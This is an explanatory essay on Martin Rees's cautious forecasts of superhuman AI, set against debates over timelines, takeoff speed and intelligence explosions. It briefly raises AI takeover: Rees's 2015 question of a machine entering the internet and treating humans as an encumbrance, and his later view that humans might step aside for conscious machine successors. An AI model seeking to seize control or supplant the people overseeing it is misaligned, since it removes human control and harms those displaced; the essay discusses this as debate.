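# When Machines Might Surpass Human Intelligence: Martin Rees's Caution and the Debate over an Intelligence Explosion

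## The two questions in the dispute: when, and how fast afterwards

Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Most AI researchers surveyed on the subject expect machines to reach human level eventually, and they disagree mainly about speed.

The disagreement involves two questions. The first is when machines will reach human level, and forecasters call a predicted date for this a *timeline*. The second is how long machines will then take to get from roughly human level to superintelligence, a period called the *takeoff*. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or decades. Someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away could still expect either a fast or a slow takeoff.

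Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, has long urged caution on both points. He expects machines to surpass human minds, but over centuries. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010, and Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, an honorary post according to the UK government's *First woman appointed as new Astronomer Royal* (2025). He also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, so his caution does not come from a lack of interest in such threats.

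### Late can be fast, and early can be slow

Answers to the two questions vary separately. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a panel of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain and how such computers would change the world. The economist Robin Hanson expected to wait about a century if engineers learn to emulate brains (copy their workings in software), and two to four centuries if they don't. Yet he thought that once such machines existed, factories could make them so quickly that the whole economy might double every month. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029 in the areas where people still led, and then to "quickly exceed" them.

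Sam Altman (2023) set out a similar grid of arrival dates and takeoff speeds in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written for OpenAI, the company he runs. He wrote that many of his colleagues thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | Ray Kurzweil in 2017: machines match people by 2029, then quickly pull ahead | Sam Altman's preference in 2023: human-level AI soon, then time to adjust |
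| **Late arrival** | Robin Hanson in 2017: a wait of one to four centuries, then an economy doubling perhaps monthly | Martin Rees, roughly: a wait of centuries and no sudden takeover |

None of these people fits a box perfectly. Kurzweil doesn't put a number on "quickly", and his books place the singularity, his name for the great break, in 2045, sixteen years after machines match humans. Hanson was describing growth across an entire economy, and he has argued at length against the idea that a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Altman's corner reflects what he prefers rather than what he forecasts, and in the same statement he expects the last stages to go "pretty quickly" even if the transition starts slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a member of the magazine's panel, belongs in neither column. He put human-like machines well over a hundred years away and declined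 to guess what they would do to the world, because he thought nobody could know what the world would be like by then.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated the two questions by giving each step of his argument its own timescale. Human-level AI comes "before long", which he took to mean within centuries. Machines smarter than any human follow "soon after", and superintelligence soon after that. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. The first step could take another hundred years without changing his estimates for the later ones. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

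The two questions are logically independent, but their answers may be connected in practice. Altman's case for an early start rests partly on the claim that reaching human-level AI early makes a slow takeoff more likely, because developers will have fewer spare chips on which to run it at once. He argues this in half a sentence, without numbers, and the conclusion is convenient for a company that builds AI, though it may still be true.

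The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes how its writer long took the term to mean that advanced AI would arrive late, while others used it to mean smooth progress without sudden jumps. Because AI that is useful partway through its development can help with the rest, a smooth takeoff might well reach the same level of capability sooner than one with a sudden jump.

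### A date means little without a definition

Machines are better at some abilities than others, so any single date for reaching "human level" depends on which abilities count, and forecasters have decided that very differently. The psychologist Gary Marcus told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that computers already far outdid brains at arithmetic and memory, but that fluent reading and reasoning about new situations could still be 20 to 50 years away.

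An undemanding threshold would be a machine that can do most office tasks. Such a machine could draft letters and reconcile accounts but still be hopeless at a large minority of office tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, sets a somewhat higher bar by requiring machines to do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The machines only have to manage this collectively, so a collection of specialised programs would qualify.

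The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the term many researchers and companies use for human-level AI. A single commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert on the institute's panel said 2050, assuming a system passes this test this century, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) said 2047.

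The magazine had asked about computers as capable as the brain, but Brooks answered about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". He put these well over a hundred years away, perhaps many hundreds, and allowed 50 to 100 years for machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs. Chalmers set consciousness aside and measured intelligence purely by what a system does. A machine could outperform every lawyer, analyst and programmer without anyone having reason to think it conscious, so a forecast of 2050 from the institute's panel and Brooks's forecast of 2117 or later could both come true.

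A small change in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The middle estimates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation seems to be mostly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. Perhaps people who are asked about occupations picture physical work, or imagine employers actually replacing workers, though the question told them to consider only whether it would be feasible.

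Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a forecast that the AI company Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That bar is in some respects higher than the forecasting institute's, since few professionals at the 90th percentile would win a Nobel Prize, and in others lower, since it does not cover every occupation. But the difference in wording is a poor explanation for a gap of more than twenty years. People looking at the same technology really do expect different things. OpenAI's description of AGI in Altman's statement, systems "generally smarter than humans", does not help to settle such a case because it comes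 with no test that anyone could apply.

### What happens in a takeoff

Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Weak forms of this feedback are ordinary. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster at finding things. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast, an effect too small to notice. The feedback would start to matter if Google's products also organised its employees' thinking, and one round of upgrades made all of them nearly 10% more productive.

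Bostrom uses the word *crossover* for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from outsiders. People disagree about how close this point is to human level. If it is close, the feedback loop of self-improvement mostly explains how fast progress is after human level. If it is far beyond, the pace in the meantime depends on how much effort human researchers and investors add.

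An *intelligence explosion* is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement, in which years of advances happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a cleverer machine would excel at it. Recursive self-improvement does not have to cause an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can keep improving itself while the pace of progress stays level or slows.

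People also call this prospect the *singularity*, a word with so many uses that it can mislead unless defined. In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a quantity growing without limit by a finite date. For example, if a machine's speed doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out such infinite growth, as Chalmers points out. He distinguishes this strict sense from a loose one, in which ever faster technological change has unforeseeable consequences, and from the moderate sense he prefers, which is Good's explosion. In popular use, the word often means the moment when machines advance beyond human understanding. Someone who dismisses the singularity may therefore be rejecting only the idea of infinite growth.

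Takeoff speed has rival measures as well, and the same word can hide a large difference:

- Bostrom times the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.
- A report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts the clock earlier. It runs from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them.
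- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looks at the economy. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* relates, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

Christiano's "slow" scenario is still very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

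People can agree on how AI will develop and still appear to disagree about the speed of takeoff, because they measure it differently. In one hypothetical case, AI goes from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it over six years, world output doubles during the last four of those years, and superintelligence follows four months later. By the plain meaning of the term, this takeoff is fast, since four months separate human level from superintelligence. Bostrom would call it moderate, and Davidson would measure it as six years. Christiano would call it slow, provided output had not already doubled within a single year.

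### Where the views part

Rees thinks that machines will overtake us, but he doesn't expect it to happen soon or suddenly. Others also expect a long wait, for their own reasons. Brooks, for example, expects one because of how much he thinks a mind involves. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect AI to take over AI research and then speed it up enormously, while a fourth camp expects AI to change nearly everything, but only as fast as firms and institutions can absorb it. The dispute about dates is partly about how to interpret test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for a wait of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust rising benchmark scores as a sign that human-level AI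 is getting closer, so a new score can leave each man's forecast unchanged. The dispute about takeoff speed is over whether better AI systems doing the research would find improvements faster than improvements become harder to find, and how long chips, experiments and human habits would delay them. The speed matters to governments even if the date is distant. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a takeoff of months would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

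## Martin Rees: sure of the direction, unsure of the speed

Rees is very confident that machines will eventually do nearly all the thinking, on Earth and beyond it, and that human thought will have been a short prelude. He is cautious about how soon and in what way this will happen. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, he wrote that people who disagree about advanced AI differ over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel".

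### What he has said since 2003

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees counted superintelligent machines among the new technologies that could do enormous harm, though bioterrorism worried him especially. He had put a question mark in the title, but his British publisher deleted it, as he recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), and the American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour*. Accounts of the argument have also grown starker. According to a podcast summary on the site of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving past 2100. But Rees later wrote that he hadn't expected humanity to wipe itself out, only that he thought we would be lucky to avoid "devastating breakdowns", in a passage Robin Hanson quotes in *On the Future by Rees*, a critical review on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

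Rees was more specific about AI in 2013, in an interview for the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*. He expected robots with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries" but did not believe in a singularity by mid-century. He said progress so far had been patchy. Machines costing a few pounds had done arithmetic faster than a brain for thirty years, and IBM's computers had since beaten the world chess champion and the best players of a television quiz, but no robot could recognise and move the pieces on a real chessboard as cleverly as a child. He thought that "later this century" robots might deal with their surroundings and with people as adeptly as we do.

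Rees's "within a few centuries" is only an upper limit, so a superhuman machine in 2070 would not prove him wrong. His only stated doubt was about a singularity by about 2050. Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, was more cautious in the same interview. He thought it "highly ambitious" to expect anything close to human creative intelligence within 50 years, and pointed out that no machine could then identify objects or speech as reliably as a person. Software now does both routinely, so part of the evidence for caution in 2013 no longer holds.

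Rees is firmer in the Edge essay, where he writes that "the cautious amongst us" think in centuries rather than decades. He gives no calculation for this. In the same year he called scientists "rotten forecasters" and wrote that nobody can predict the path of technology several decades ahead, since today's smartphones would have seemed like magic twenty years earlier. It is hard to hold both views firmly, because if technology is that unpredictable, superhuman machines within several decades are hard to rule out. His "centuries" is probably best taken as a cautious starting assumption, made with little evidence.

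*On the Future* (2018) is just as loose about timing. Rees writes that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us. But he also writes that, if present technical trends continue unimpeded, some people now living might have their thoughts and memories downloaded into a machine. A child born in 2018 could live to about 2110, so this would have to happen within a century. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2019), a lecture on the book's themes, he said it was not yet clear whether autonomous robots would show superhuman capabilities or be "idiot savants", brilliant at narrow tasks but helpless at the rest. In 2013 he had wanted people to make sure that robots stayed idiot savants, so that they could not outwit us.

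In 2023 Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since then he has sounded less worried about AI itself. According to Suze Kundu, in *TL;DR Shorts*, a video series for researchers, he said in late 2024 that the hype was exaggerated and that people should worry more about things going wrong than about a superintelligence taking over. The podcast Keen On America, which interviewed him, describes him as "very skeptical" of takeover scenarios.

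Rees could sign the statement and still be sceptical. The statement gives no probability, and someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it. Rees reasons this way about other dangers. In the preface to the 2021 paperback of *On the Future*, he argues for spending heavily to guard against improbable events so devastating that "one occurrence is too many". Still, a reader who knew only that he had signed would think he fears a takeover more than he does.

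Rees gave much the same answer about dates from 2013 to 2019, and in later interviews he reportedly doubted the hype and the prospect of a takeover without giving a new estimate. His tone about a takeover has changed more. In 2015 he raised, as a serious question, whether a computer could develop "a mind of its own", get into the internet and the devices connected to it, and treat humans as an encumbrance. Ten years later, with far more capable systems in use, he was playing down that possibility.

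He therefore doubts three separate things: that superhuman machines are near, that any technology keeps improving exponentially, and that a machine will seize control. A person could share one doubt and reject the others. Someone who expects superhuman machines by 2035, for example, might still think they will do as they are told. None of these doubts weakens his conviction that machines will prevail in the end, which rests on the limits of brains and the length of time ahead.

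### What a brain cannot outgrow

Rees's argument that machines will eventually surpass humans starts from biology. He wrote in the Edge essay that "wet" organic brains face chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power, and that ours may already be close to those limits. Silicon computers do not face them, and he thought their further development could be as dramatic as the evolution from single-celled organisms to humans.

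Brains and computers do have very different physical limits. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the resting body uses, and it has to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at little more than 100 metres a second, whereas signals in a cable travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Engineers can make a computer as big as a warehouse, and one that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

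However, more hardware does not guarantee more intelligence. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and the cheap calculator, Rees's own example, was for decades better at arithmetic than any person without being clever in any wider sense. Someone has to find the right way to organise the processing power, and the limits of brains don't show how long this will take. People have also already overcome some of the limits of the individual brain. Writing, mathematics and laboratories let millions of them work on one problem, and together they know more physics than any single scientist could hold in mind.

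So the argument is good evidence that the upper limit for machines is higher than for brains, but it gives no evidence of when machines will pass us. Rees's claim that "machines will prevail" also depends on people surviving and continuing to build them, and he is less sure of this than of the technology. In his 2021 preface, he allows that a collapse this century could spread so far that the survivors never rebuild civilisation at its present level.

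Rees expects the largest changes to happen away from Earth. He argues that settlers on Mars would have strong reasons to alter themselves with genetic engineering and implants, and would be beyond the reach of regulators. If they became wholly electronic, they would not need air and might prefer zero gravity. Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018) quotes him calling this a new, non-Darwinian kind of evolution. He has also described it as "secular intelligent design", in which people, and later machines, choose what their successors will be like.

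Hanson suspects Rees of using the Martian setting to reassure readers that they can avoid the posthuman future by staying at home. Hanson expects most economic activity to stay on Earth until the planet fills up, because it gains from being near other economic activity. He thinks any enhancement that helps a Martian compete would help people here too. The AI industry has so far fit his expectation, with its data centres on Earth, close to power stations, engineers and customers.

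### A thousand years against a billion

Rees thinks about the future as a cosmologist. He told Robert McLachlan in *On the future* (2019) that an awareness of the far future is the main thing that sets a cosmologist's view apart. The Earth has billions of years ahead of it, and on that timescale the disagreement over dates is tiny. If a billion years were squeezed into a single calendar year, the gap between a forecast of superhuman machines in 2050 and a forecast of 2250 would last about six seconds.

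This is the right way to look at some questions, such as which kind of mind will do most of the thinking over the whole history of the Earth. If machines take over and then last for a billion years, the answer is machines, whether that happens this century or in the year 3000.

Another question is what an alien intelligence would be like, which Rees takes up in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. In remarks reported in Futurism's *Eminent Astrophysicist Issues a Dire Warning on AI and Alien Life*, he calls the period of organic intelligence "a thin sliver" between early life and the long era of the machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a species spends 10,000 years as an organic technological civilisation and its machines then last a billion years. An astronomer who detected its signals at a random moment would have about one chance in 100,000 of catching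 the organic phase. Adding two centuries to that phase would hardly change the odds. This conclusion depends heavily on the machines lasting, which nobody has observed.

Two hundred years is negligible in the history of the Earth, but it is most of the history of the United States, and a delay that long matters to a government. If superhuman machines arrive in 2035, the people who have to deal with them are already in office, in laboratories or at school. If they arrive in 2235, everyone now alive will be dead, and the laws passed this year will matter mainly as precedents.

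Someone who cares about the next billion years also has reason to care a great deal about how superhuman machines arrive, and to want enough time to prepare. If two centuries are negligible against a billion years, then waiting that long for the machines would take almost nothing from the far future, while botching their arrival might take everything. Rees seems to accept this reasoning when he isn't talking about AI. He writes that what happens this century will "resonate for thousands of years". In the 2019 lecture he objects to economists whose discount rates (the percentage by which they reduce the value of future benefits for each year of waiting) in effect write off whatever happens after 2050. On climate he favours paying an insurance premium now to protect people in the twenty-second century. His cosmic perspective is a reason to think the direction matters more than the date, but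 it isn't evidence that superhuman machines are far off.

### Sputnik, the jumbo jet and the end of a surge

AI is surging now, but Rees argues that we should not presume this will continue, because other machines once improved just as spectacularly and then slowed. As Kundu reports it, he says that progress climbs fast and then levels off, rather than continuing uniformly and exponentially. Only twelve years separated Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from the first Moon landing, but spaceflight has advanced very little since. Fifty years separated the first transatlantic flight from the jumbo jet, and airliners have barely changed in the half century since.

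Sound mathematics supports the warning. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version, the growth rate is r × (1 − x/K), where x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial rate. When x is a tenth of K, growth still runs at 90% of its initial rate. An engineer with noisy measurements could easily mistake that for endless exponential growth, so a steep curve is poor evidence that the steepness will last.

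But it is equally poor evidence that the ceiling is close. Levelling-off would keep superhuman machines centuries away only if the ceiling were close, and Rees's own examples don't show that it is. If the current surge in AI began around 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, a surge as long as the one from Sputnik to the Moon landing would have ended in 2024. One as long as the period from the first Atlantic crossing to the jumbo jet would last until 2062. That is later than the median dates of 2047 and 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for a demanding version of human-level AI, so AI could level off as Rees describes and still surpass humans first.

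The earlier surges stopped for different reasons. Airliners settled just below the speed of sound because drag rises steeply there. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but most airlines didn't want it because it burned too much fuel and made too much noise. Flying still became much safer and cheaper, so aviation plateaued in speed but not in every respect. Crewed spaceflight stalled because the United States had won its race and stopped paying for another. Spaceflight may be the more worrying precedent for AI, which also depends on continued funding, in its case very large sums from investors.

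Rees's lecture also contains a counterexample. He says the practical case for sending people into space has weakened with each advance in robots and miniaturisation, and he asks his audience to consider how much better a probe engineers could build today than in the 1990s. Computing kept improving through the decades in which rockets and airliners did not, and it is more closely related to AI than aviation is. Some measures of progress in computing did level off, such as processor clock speeds, which stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, and chipmakers turned to putting more processors on each chip. In 2013, Rees expected a "sustained, if not enhanced" rate of innovation in information science.

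The usual reply to the aviation argument is that aircraft do not design aircraft, while AI systems can do some of the work that produces better AI systems. Rough Type's *The last invention* recounts that I. J. Good called a machine cleverer than humans our last invention for this reason. If that is right, aviation developed without the feedback that matters for AI.

The reply identifies a real difference, but it succeeds only if a shortage of research effort would otherwise slow AI down. Airliners stopped getting faster because of drag and fuel costs, and a million more engineers working day and night for free would still have faced both. If AI runs short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, automated researchers may likewise propose far more ideas than anyone can test. Even where research effort is the bottleneck, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and economists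 have some measurements of this.

A weaker kind of feedback has existed for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Engineers have used computers to design computer chips, and the chips improved quickly but at a manageable rate, because human designers remained part of the process and their speed limited it. The argument that "aircraft do not design aircraft" becomes strong only when machines do most of the designing, testing and deciding. Until then, AI resembles the chip industry more than it resembles aviation or Good's machine.

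The philosopher Toby Ord takes a middle position that fits this evidence better than Rees's analogy does. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord judged that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. But he thought an explosion credible enough to prepare for. Rees has good historical grounds for thinking an explosion probably won't happen, but not for a timescale of centuries, particularly since his own argument about brains implies that machines could eventually far surpass us.

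Many of Rees's colleagues plainly think the levelling-off has not begun. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president of their "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Mathematicians led the appeal, which is expert opinion rather than a measurement of AI progress. Still, it came nearly two years after Rees had warned against presuming that the surge would last, and from people well placed to judge what the newest systems can do in their own subject.

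### Why failing grids and new viruses worry him more

The disasters that Rees fears most could happen with existing technology, whereas nobody has yet invented a superintelligence that could rebel. *Keen On America* reports him saying that the chance of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years is perhaps higher than it has ever been. He has network failures and engineered disease in mind.

Rich societies depend on electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time deliveries. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), Rees wrote that a break in supply chains would empty supermarket shelves within days, and he compared such failures to the 2008 financial crisis, when trouble in one part of the system spread to the rest. A grid failure stops pumps, tills and telephones together, so people trying to repair one network have to work without the others. Rees thinks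 society could then collapse within two or three days. The cause might be an attack or an ordinary malfunction, and it would not require a machine with goals of its own.

Part of this fear is that we might rely too heavily on artificial intelligence. Rees said in 2019 that AI already managed fast-changing networks such as traffic and electricity better than people could, and that engineers cannot always trace a bug in an AI system. A city that lets such a system run its electricity grid gets a better-run grid on most days, but when the system fails, nobody may know why or remember how to run the grid by hand.

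In biology, Rees worries about how few people it would take to cause a disaster. Researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands showed around 2012 that it was surprisingly easy to make influenza more transmissible, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments of this type. Making a dangerous virus takes small equipment with many innocent uses, whereas an atomic bomb needs large special-purpose facilities that inspectors can find. In the Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), a talk on the book, Rees said that "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone". He told Ian Tucker in the *Observer* (2019) that governments have had minimal success enforcing drug and tax laws globally, and he expects them to have no more success with rules on biotechnology and computing.

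In 2003 Rees estimated a 50% chance that biological terrorism or error would kill a million people by 2020, and he later bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $200 on it. Hanson called the estimate "crazy huge" and said he and many others would also have taken the bet. Covid-19 then killed millions, but investigators still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident, so the pandemic does not show who judged the odds better.

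Covid bears on Rees's related claim that modern societies are more brittle than medieval ones: English villages kept going when the Black Death halved their populations, whereas order today could break down once hospitals overflow, before even 1% of people have died. His 2018 book set the danger point even lower, at a fraction of 1% infected, and Hanson replied that social order would be fine with 1% infected. Covid went on to infect far more people than that. By early 2021 it had killed about 0.3% of the population in Britain and the United States, as Rees notes in his preface, and it had overwhelmed hospitals in many places. It caused great disruption but no general collapse. That favours Hanson, although deaths stayed well below 1%, and a disease three times as deadly, or one that killed mostly children and nurses, would be a harder test.

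The preface lists the threats that Rees thinks the world is refusing to face: a massive cyber-attack, bio-error or bioterror, a cascading failure of infrastructure and an accidental nuclear war. It does not include a machine takeover. This ranking depends on his view of when superhuman machines will arrive more than he makes explicit. If they are centuries off, putting viruses and power cuts first makes sense. But if they might arrive within twenty years, we could face both kinds of danger in the same period, and the claim that we are preparing for the wrong apocalypse needs a separate argument that such machines would stay under control. In his reported remarks, Rees doubts that machines will take over but does not give that argument.

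The dangers also overlap. An AI system that can guide a novice through laboratory work makes engineered disease more likely, and one that is good at finding flaws in software makes attacks on networks easier. A person could agree with Rees about what would directly cause the harm and still think AI is the most important thing to watch.

### Successors he might welcome

In *On the Future*, Rees argues that whether the replacement of humans by machines would be a tragedy depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they are what philosophers call zombies, which behave like conscious beings but have no inner experience, the posthuman future looks bleak. If they are conscious, he asks why we should not welcome "their future hegemony". On this view, a universe full of minds that understand it far better than we can would be better than one where thought stopped at the human level.

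Rees took this further in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, a podcast interview released by The Trajectory on 1 August 2025. According to The Trajectory's summary, he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. He thinks the real tragedy, on this summary, would be wasting the chance to start that more varied future, rather than losing our species.

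Hanson complains that, in the book, Rees doesn't argue with the many people who strongly disagree. They have a case. A conscious machine could be miserable or cruel, so consciousness alone does not make it a good successor. People giving way gradually over centuries, perhaps by merging with machines, is also different from machines pushing them aside in a decade against their will. Rees's long timescale makes it easier for him to imagine the gentler version.

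Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, either. Rees wrote in 2015 that once robots observe and interpret the world as well as we do, we would have no more reason to call them zombies than to call other people zombies. But we infer that other people are conscious partly because they have brains and bodies like our own, which robots lack. A system trained on human writing could also describe feelings fluently without having any. If people stepped aside for such a machine and it turned out not to be conscious, they would have brought about the future that Rees calls bleak.

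Rees welcomes the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence in the distant future, and mostly beyond Earth. He "certainly wouldn't wish for" such rapid changes on Earth. In the 2019 lecture, he wanted governments to employ many more human carers so that old people would receive real, not synthetic, empathy and children would hear stories from people who can share their emotions.

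## The view that human-level machines are many decades or centuries away

Rees has never explained how he arrives at "centuries". Others who expect a long wait do give reasons, most of them specific enough to check against what machines can do at the end of 2026.

IEEE Spectrum's June 2017 panel is a good record of opinion from just before large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that now power chatbots. Its answers about when computers would match the brain ranged from 2029 (Kurzweil) to two to four centuries away (Hanson). Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a Swiss AI laboratory, answered "soon". Bostrom thought a few decades was credible but was very unsure in both directions. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, gave no date because he thought machines might lack traits such as caring and empathy for a long time. Brooks answered "well over 100 years", but this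 is hard to compare with the other answers because he added consciousness to the question.

### Where the sceptics stand now

Three of the panel's sceptics have given newer answers. In January 2018 Brooks made predictions with dates attached, which he reviews every year, and he did so again in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Hanson gave an estimate in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from about 2022, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were news. Marcus has published a list of predictions for 2026.

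| | In 2017 | Most recently |
|---|---|---|
| **Rodney Brooks** | Well over 100 years; 50 to 100 for a machine like a dog | A dog-like robot no earlier than 2048; a six-year-old's understanding of people not before 2050 |
| **Robin Hanson** | About a century with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | A median of roughly 2150, and "pretty sure" it won't be within 30 years |
| **Gary Marcus** | 20 to 50 years for fluent reading and reasoning | No human-level AI in 2026 or 2027 |

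Hanson's view has barely changed, though he gave his answer before most of the progress described below. Marcus now claims much less than he did, since ruling out human-level machines within two years is compatible with almost any forecast.

Brooks's 2048 is the earliest date he thinks possible, not his best guess, so it doesn't necessarily revise the 50 to 100 years he gave the magazine for dogs seven months earlier. The prediction can fail only if a dog-like robot appears before 2048, and it would count as correct even if one took another thousand years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, but that judgment also covers his predictions about electric cars and space tourism. His record is good evidence that new machines reach customers later than their makers promise, but weak evidence about when a machine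 will think as well as a person.

### Computing power without a design

Schmidhuber based his prediction of "soon" on the price of computing, which he said had fallen about tenfold every five years since the 1940s. At that rate, cheap devices would go from the raw computing power of one brain to that of ten billion brains in fifty years.

Brooks objects that having powerful computers isn't the same as knowing how to build a mind. He compared AI with flight in an essay discussed in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. People had been building winged aircraft for a century before Russ Tedrake's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped with the calculations, but the advance came from working out the mathematics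 of a stalling wing.

Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and had settled by 1960 on the kind that today's networks use. Yet neural networks did not become the dominant method for labelling images until 2012, and language models took another decade. If human-level AI needs four more such ideas, one after another, and each takes fifteen years, it is sixty years away.

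Brooks was right that a design was missing in 2017, but in the same month as the panel, researchers at Google released *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Engineers then made great progress by building larger transformers and training them on more text. Brooks deserves some credit, because he predicted in January 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from papers already published. He didn't know which papers, and he admits he was lucky with the date.

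A missing idea may take sixty years to find or may be about to be published, and nobody knows how many are still missing. So the argument shows that cheap computing is not enough, but not how long the wait will be. MIRI makes the same point using flight. Someone in 1850 had decent grounds for doubting that flying machines would arrive within sixty years, but no grounds for confidence that they were centuries away, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Brooks's comparison can also be used against him. Airliners carried people across oceans long before any aircraft could perch on a branch, so machines might do most intellectual work while still failing at things a bird or a child finds easy.

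### Theorems and dishwashers

Seeing and moving have proved harder to automate than much of what people find difficult. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after their colleague Hans Moravec. People don't notice how hard it is to cross a room because they never have to think about it. The usual explanation for the paradox is that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve good eyes and limbs, whereas people have done algebra for only a few thousand.

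Brooks compares robots with children. A four-year-old in a strange house can get round the furniture, climb the stairs and open a door with a kind of handle she has never seen. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were light. By July 2026, Brooks had seen no convincing demonstration of a robot doing either, even in a laboratory. He co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he has experience with real household floors. Humanoid robots can dance and turn somersaults, but they do so on hard floors, using moves that their makers have optimised for that exact surface, and a towel left on the floor would be a hazard.

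Brooks expects robot hands in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. He blames the way engineers train robots. A carer helping a frail man out of bed adjusts to his weight and balance through touch, but a video of her doing it doesn't record the forces she feels. Brooks thinks most current training ignores these forces, which leaves robots as "just apps with legs and arms". But suction grippers have improved a great deal, partly because the soft cup bends to fit whatever it picks up, so the software has less to work out.

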